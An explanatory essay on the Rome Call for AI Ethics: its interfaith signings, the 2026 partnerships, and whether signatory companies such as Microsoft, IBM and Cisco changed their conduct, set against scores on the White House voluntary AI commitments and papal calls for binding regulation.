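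Awareness affects a product only if people ask for something specific. Rossi said that clients of technology firms increasingly want reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy, but she didn't connect this with religion. Religious bodies could influence products more directly through the software they buy for the many schools and hospitals they run, though the organisers don't seem to have proposed this. A Catholic hospital group could refuse to buy a diagnostic system unless the supplier explained the system's results in a way that doctors could check. The supplier's engineers would then have a reason to build in explanations, whether or not their company had signed the Call.

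Bhai Sahib Mohinder Singh, who chairs a Sikh organisation and spoke at the Hiroshima ceremony, valued the Call as "a much-needed global moral check". That May, Paglia and Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah had considered extending the Call to all religions to strengthen its moral force. A company that has signed next to religious leaders might drop a product to avoid the embarrassment of one of them accusing it of breaking its word. Welby came fairly close to addressing companies directly when he said at his signing that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers", as the Catholic magazine Light of Truth reported.

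But the Call has no procedure for complaints, so a religious leader would have to speak out alone against a company that the Vatican treats as a partner. Pressure on states may be even weaker. The Chief Rabbinate is an Israeli state institution, and bin Bayyah chairs the Emirates' official council for religious rulings. His secretary general told Aletihad that the forum's commitment to the Call reflected the country's "leadership vision in technology". Leaders in that position can probably get their governments to listen but are unlikely to campaign against them in public.

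Finally, Paglia stressed peace at both events. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Abrahamic commitment to the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2023), he links the interfaith signing to the need for "paths of peace, mutual respect, dialogue and community". A developer who took this seriously might refuse to work on weapons, or design a military system so that it could not fire without a person's approval. However, the organisers addressed their appeal to the international community, and none of the six principles mentions weapons. A company could sell targeting software to an army and still claim to follow all six, although this would fit badly with the 2020 text's hope that AI will help to "build and maintain international peace".

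The peace they had in mind included peace between the religions themselves. The Hiroshima meeting took place nine months into the war in Gaza, when it was hard to bring Muslim and Jewish representatives together. Ciucci, who helped to organise it, told Religion News Service that if religions sit down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but that they can work together for the good of humanity. On this view, AI is partly an occasion for religions to cooperate, and their cooperation would be worthwhile even if AI developers ignored it.

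### The agreements of 2026

The newest partnerships continue this work through teaching and dialogue. The RenAIssance Foundation has a three-year agreement with the University for Peace, which the UN General Assembly established. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2026, and Ciucci presented it in Rome on 14 March. The foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) lists joint postgraduate courses, conferences, publications and exchanges of staff and students, with the details left to later agreements. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between cultures and religions. Its graduates might work for developers or regulators, so any effect on products would take years.

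On 16 November 2026 the Academy signed a memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace that gives interreligious dialogue a central place. The two had already signed a memorandum in May 2023, on ethical issues in research and development, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported at the time, though the RenAIssance Foundation calls the 2026 agreement "a new partnership". Pegoraro had met the forum's secretary general in June 2026 to discuss research, education and the training of leaders, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026).

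Religions for Peace may offer a more practical test. Its Japanese branch helped organise the Hiroshima signing and publishes the six principles and the addendum on its website. The international network plans a World Assembly in Abu Dhabi in 2027, with more than 1,000 religious leaders. According to Religions for Peace (2026), the delegates will adapt the organisation's standing rules to the age of AI. If the delegates wrote the six principles into those rules, religious leaders would have to apply the Call to their own use of AI. There is no sign yet that the delegates plan to do so.

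## Has signing changed what companies do, and is law needed too?

No company seems to have said publicly that it changed a product, gave up a sale or rewrote an internal rule because it had signed the Rome Call. Signing may still have had an effect, since companies rarely explain why they drop a project, and their managers may not know which of several influences was decisive. But the Call is now more than six years old, and both the foundation and the companies had good reason to publicise any example they knew of.

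### What the foundation and the companies report

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers the year to October 2023, describes signing as "a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design". Nearly everything in the report is an event or a signature, and it doesn't mention any signatory's product, sale or internal rule. For example, deans of Latin American universities signed after meeting Francis, and Brad Smith promoted three videos about the Call, which got "thousands of views". The foundation's study centre had written one paper, on governments' use of AI to manage migration, and planned to interview Germany's migration office for a sequel. Such interviews might reach officials who choose software, but the foundation had no results yet. Only two of the five large technology companies had signed by October 2023, though, so a report on a later year might include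 more about what companies did.

IBM published one of the fuller company accounts after reaffirming its commitment to the Call at Hiroshima. It describes an AI ethics board that oversees its internal processes, staff guidelines and risk assessments, and considers this approach central to watsonx, its platform for data and AI. It also says Stanford recognised its Granite language model as one of the most transparent major models. The Call asks for this kind of result, but IBM traces its approach to principles it introduced in 2018, two years before the Call, and doesn't name anything it did differently after signing.

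Later signings were also described as extending commitments the companies already had. When Cisco joined, Paglia told the Holy See Press Office that the next step was to combine "the already present corporate commitment" with the Call's principles. Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, said that his company was "deepening" its commitment to ethical AI, according to the RenAIssance Foundation. Neither company announced a product it would change. Qualcomm and Salesforce signed only in 2025, and a chip or a large software product can take years to develop, so it may be too early to expect much from them.

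The best hint that a signatory has given up sales on ethical grounds comes from Microsoft. The Next Web reported on 2 March 2020 that the company claimed "significant sales have been cut off" on the recommendation of its AI ethics committee. Microsoft had signed the Call only three days before the report, so the Call can't have been the cause. If the claim is true, an internal committee with enough authority can stop a sale. The Call would probably have to work through such a committee, for instance if members used the Call's six principles to argue against a contract.

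Organisations that join must report on what they have done, but the foundation doesn't seem to have published any of these reports, or a list of who has sent one. Nobody appears to check the reports either. The conditions on the Rome Call website include no procedure for removing a signatory, and the foundation is not known to have removed one. Without checks, the public record can't show whether signatories have kept their word.

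### The problem of attribution

Suppose Cisco withdrew a camera system because it misidentified dark-skinned people more often than others. The withdrawal would fit the Call's impartiality principle, and the foundation could reasonably praise it. But fairness was already one of Cisco's own six principles, so the company might have withdrawn the system anyway. To credit the Call, someone would need to know what Cisco would have done without it. Meeting minutes in which managers cited the Call would help, as would a change soon after signing that similar companies did not make.

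The Call's influence would be easier to see where it asks for more than a company's existing rules do. Cisco lists its other principles as transparency, accountability, privacy, security and reliability. None of them obviously covers the 2020 text's demand that everyone be able to benefit from AI. If Cisco began to design equipment for clinics that couldn't afford its usual products, and its managers said the Call was the reason, that would be much better evidence than another fairness test. The same applies to Microsoft, whose principles also resembled the Call's before it signed.

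Most of the companies that build the leading AI models appear not to have signed the Call, and so have made no promise to the Academy. When Salesforce joined in October 2025, the RenAIssance Foundation named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as technology leaders that had already signed. The list wasn't complete, but it would almost certainly have included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Amazon if any of them had signed. There is no evidence that they have signed since. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek also appear not to have signed.

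### How companies have kept other pledges

Nobody seems to have scored companies on the Rome Call, but researchers have done so for a similar pledge. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from fifteen companies, and Apple joined the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangers. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on about three quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

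The average score was 53%. The table gives the results for some of the companies, with their status under the Rome Call at the time.

| Company | Score on the White House commitments | Had it signed the Rome Call? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | No |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | No |
| Google | 76.7% | No |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Yes, in 2020 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | No |
| IBM | 53.3% | Yes, in 2020 |
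| Salesforce | 50.0% | No, it signed in 2025 |
| Apple | 13.3% | No |

Three companies that had not signed the Rome Call scored higher than both that had. Two signatories are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the White House commitments only partly overlap with the Call's principles. Still, companies clearly did not need to sign the Call to score highly. Salesforce's score may be more useful because it provides a baseline from before the company signed. Someone could repeat the scoring in a few years, although a higher score might have other causes, such as new laws.

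Companies tended to score best on commitments that suited them. All sixteen published what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which is close to the Call's aims for education. Eleven companies, including IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it. The zero may be a little unfair to IBM, because it releases its Granite models openly and so has less to steal.

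The results for labelling AI-generated images and sound are more encouraging. The eight companies whose tools generate such content averaged about 84%. Many of them follow a common technical standard for recording where a file comes from, and several help run the body behind it. Benanti asks for much the same thing in his addendum. A signatory could do that part with existing tools, but no comparable standard defines when AI is "reliable".

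Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum publishes technical advice on carrying out safety commitments. That advice may have helped, or the members may just be the companies with the most safety staff and the most to publish. The first seven companies to make the White House commitments also scored higher, at 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Good scores among Rome Call signatories would be just as hard to interpret, because the Academy asks candidates to show a record of investing in AI ethics before they join.

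These scores measure what companies publish, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company can protect its models well but keep the details secret. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also did not measure how the companies behaved before 2023, so the 53% does not measure the pledge's effect. Even so, the Rome Call will probably not produce better results, because its duties are less precise.

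### Whether a code changes what developers do

The Academy also hopes to influence the people who write software. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code of ethics influences them, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios and asked what they would do. Some had to consider the code first and others did not. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that the team was "unable to find any effect".

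The experiment looked at how people answered imaginary cases after briefly reading a text. An employer that signs the Call can do much more, such as training staff for months or refusing to release a product that fails a test. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the hope that engineers will behave differently after reading the six principles.

In a study summarised by It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site about software research, participants who already knew a news story about a bad practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may be more careful anyway. But if the effect is real, engineers might learn more from Benanti's story about the refused loan than from the word "impartiality".

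Some AI companies rarely mention ethics in their technical documents. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* describes a study of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek. In technical documents from three of them, terms for responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words. Counting words is a crude method, since an engineer can test for bias without using any of the terms. The researchers concluded that policymakers who want responsible behaviour will have to regulate or reward it. None of the four companies appears to have signed the Call, so the study can't show whether signatories do better.

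### Ethics washing and the case for pledges

The Next Web reported the accusation that companies use ethics programmes to avoid regulation by appearing to police themselves. It also argued that big technology companies had accepted that rules were coming and now wanted to shape them. Its example was Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who publicly asked for more regulation and suggested what form it should take, while the EU was preparing rules and American lawmakers were threatening to break up his company.

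The charge that companies back ethics pledges to avoid regulation doesn't fit the Call very well, because its sponsors asked for regulation. The charge that companies use such pledges to weaken regulation fits better, because Microsoft commented on the draft and the sponsors proposed no specific limits, even on facial recognition. Proving it would require evidence that a signatory had used the Call to weaken a law, and no such case seems to have come to light. The EU later passed its AI Act, which places binding duties on companies, so the Call at least did not prevent legislation there.

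A pledge can also mislead people unintentionally. Wang and colleagues point out that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The Vatican's moral standing probably increases this risk, since people may assume that the Academy has checked the company's conduct.

The best argument for pledges starts from the fact that legislation takes years. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary commitments are faster and more flexible, and that they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. For instance, a bank that had signed the Call could start giving refused applicants explanations like Benanti's. If the bank published the results, legislators would learn what such explanations cost and whether customers understood them.

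A pledge can also help people inside a company. Skeet argues in *Collaborative AI Governance Arrives at the White House* that company guidelines and fears of liability keep many people who work with AI from being as open about it as they want to be. When their employer has publicly promised openness, they have a stronger argument for it. She hopes pledges will help legislation along but doesn't think they replace it. The later scores only partly support her optimism, since half the companies received no points for encouraging outsiders to report faults.

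Pledges can also cross borders, which matters to a Church that has members in almost every country but no power to regulate outside the Vatican. In RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), the political scientist Patrick Roberts argues that the language of dignity can reach a wide audience, including technology companies. He imagines an algorithm that bars someone from a flight without explanation. He writes that dignity implies people should stay involved in such decisions, though it is not a right the passenger can enforce in court. To get the decision reversed, the passenger would still need a law, or at least an airline's appeal procedure.

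Voluntary commitments can outlast a government. President Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI, but the companies' promises to the White House remained in place, though they were no easier to enforce. Wang and colleagues also warn that voluntary measures are less likely to reorganise supply chains. This is a serious weakness for the Call, because Microsoft's signature does not commit the hospitals that use its software.

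### What the popes have asked for

Francis wanted binding rules as well as the Call. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he urged nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He said regulation should encourage good practice as well as prevent harm. Six months later, he told G7 leaders that he welcomed the signing of the Rome Call.

Leo XIV has put more stress on institutions. At the Academy's meeting on 30 October 2026, he said that people recognise the right direction but are not doing enough to move forward. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. The Call offers shared principles, but it has no independent overseer and no remedy for a patient or borrower harmed by a signatory's system.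 A remedy usually requires a court or regulator with power over the company.

Leo based much of the speech on the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, citing it for the duty to guide, change and, when necessary, refuse applications of AI, and for the need for effective international institutions. He also urged states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. These demands go well beyond the Call but don't replace it, because institutions need principles to apply. Leo complained that the principles already exist but there aren't enough institutions to apply them.

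The Vatican's new commission on AI is not the kind of institution he described. Leo approved it in May 2026, and the Academy is one of its seven members. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which coordinates the commission for the first year, says in *Pope Leo XIV* that the members will share information about their work, talk to experts and support local Churches. They will also discuss policies on the use of AI within the Holy See. The commission has no stated power over companies, though the Holy See could use those policies to require its own suppliers to follow the six principles.

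Some Vatican remarks are less critical of ethical codes than they sound. Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* reported that, before the encyclical appeared, the president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology said Leo knew an ethical approach to AI was not enough. He meant that people also need the Christian vision of humanity and creation, and he was not asking for penalties or inspectors.

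Pegoraro defended the Call on 25 May 2026, the day the encyclical came out, at a conference that the Academy organised with the consulting firm Deloitte. He said in the Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026) that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today". He argued that AI can help people but cannot decide on its own what is right or what deserves protection, so the responsibility remains with human beings. This argument defends the Call's values, and a Catholic who wants strict laws on AI could agree with all of it. Pegoraro did not give an example of a company that had changed its conduct after signing.
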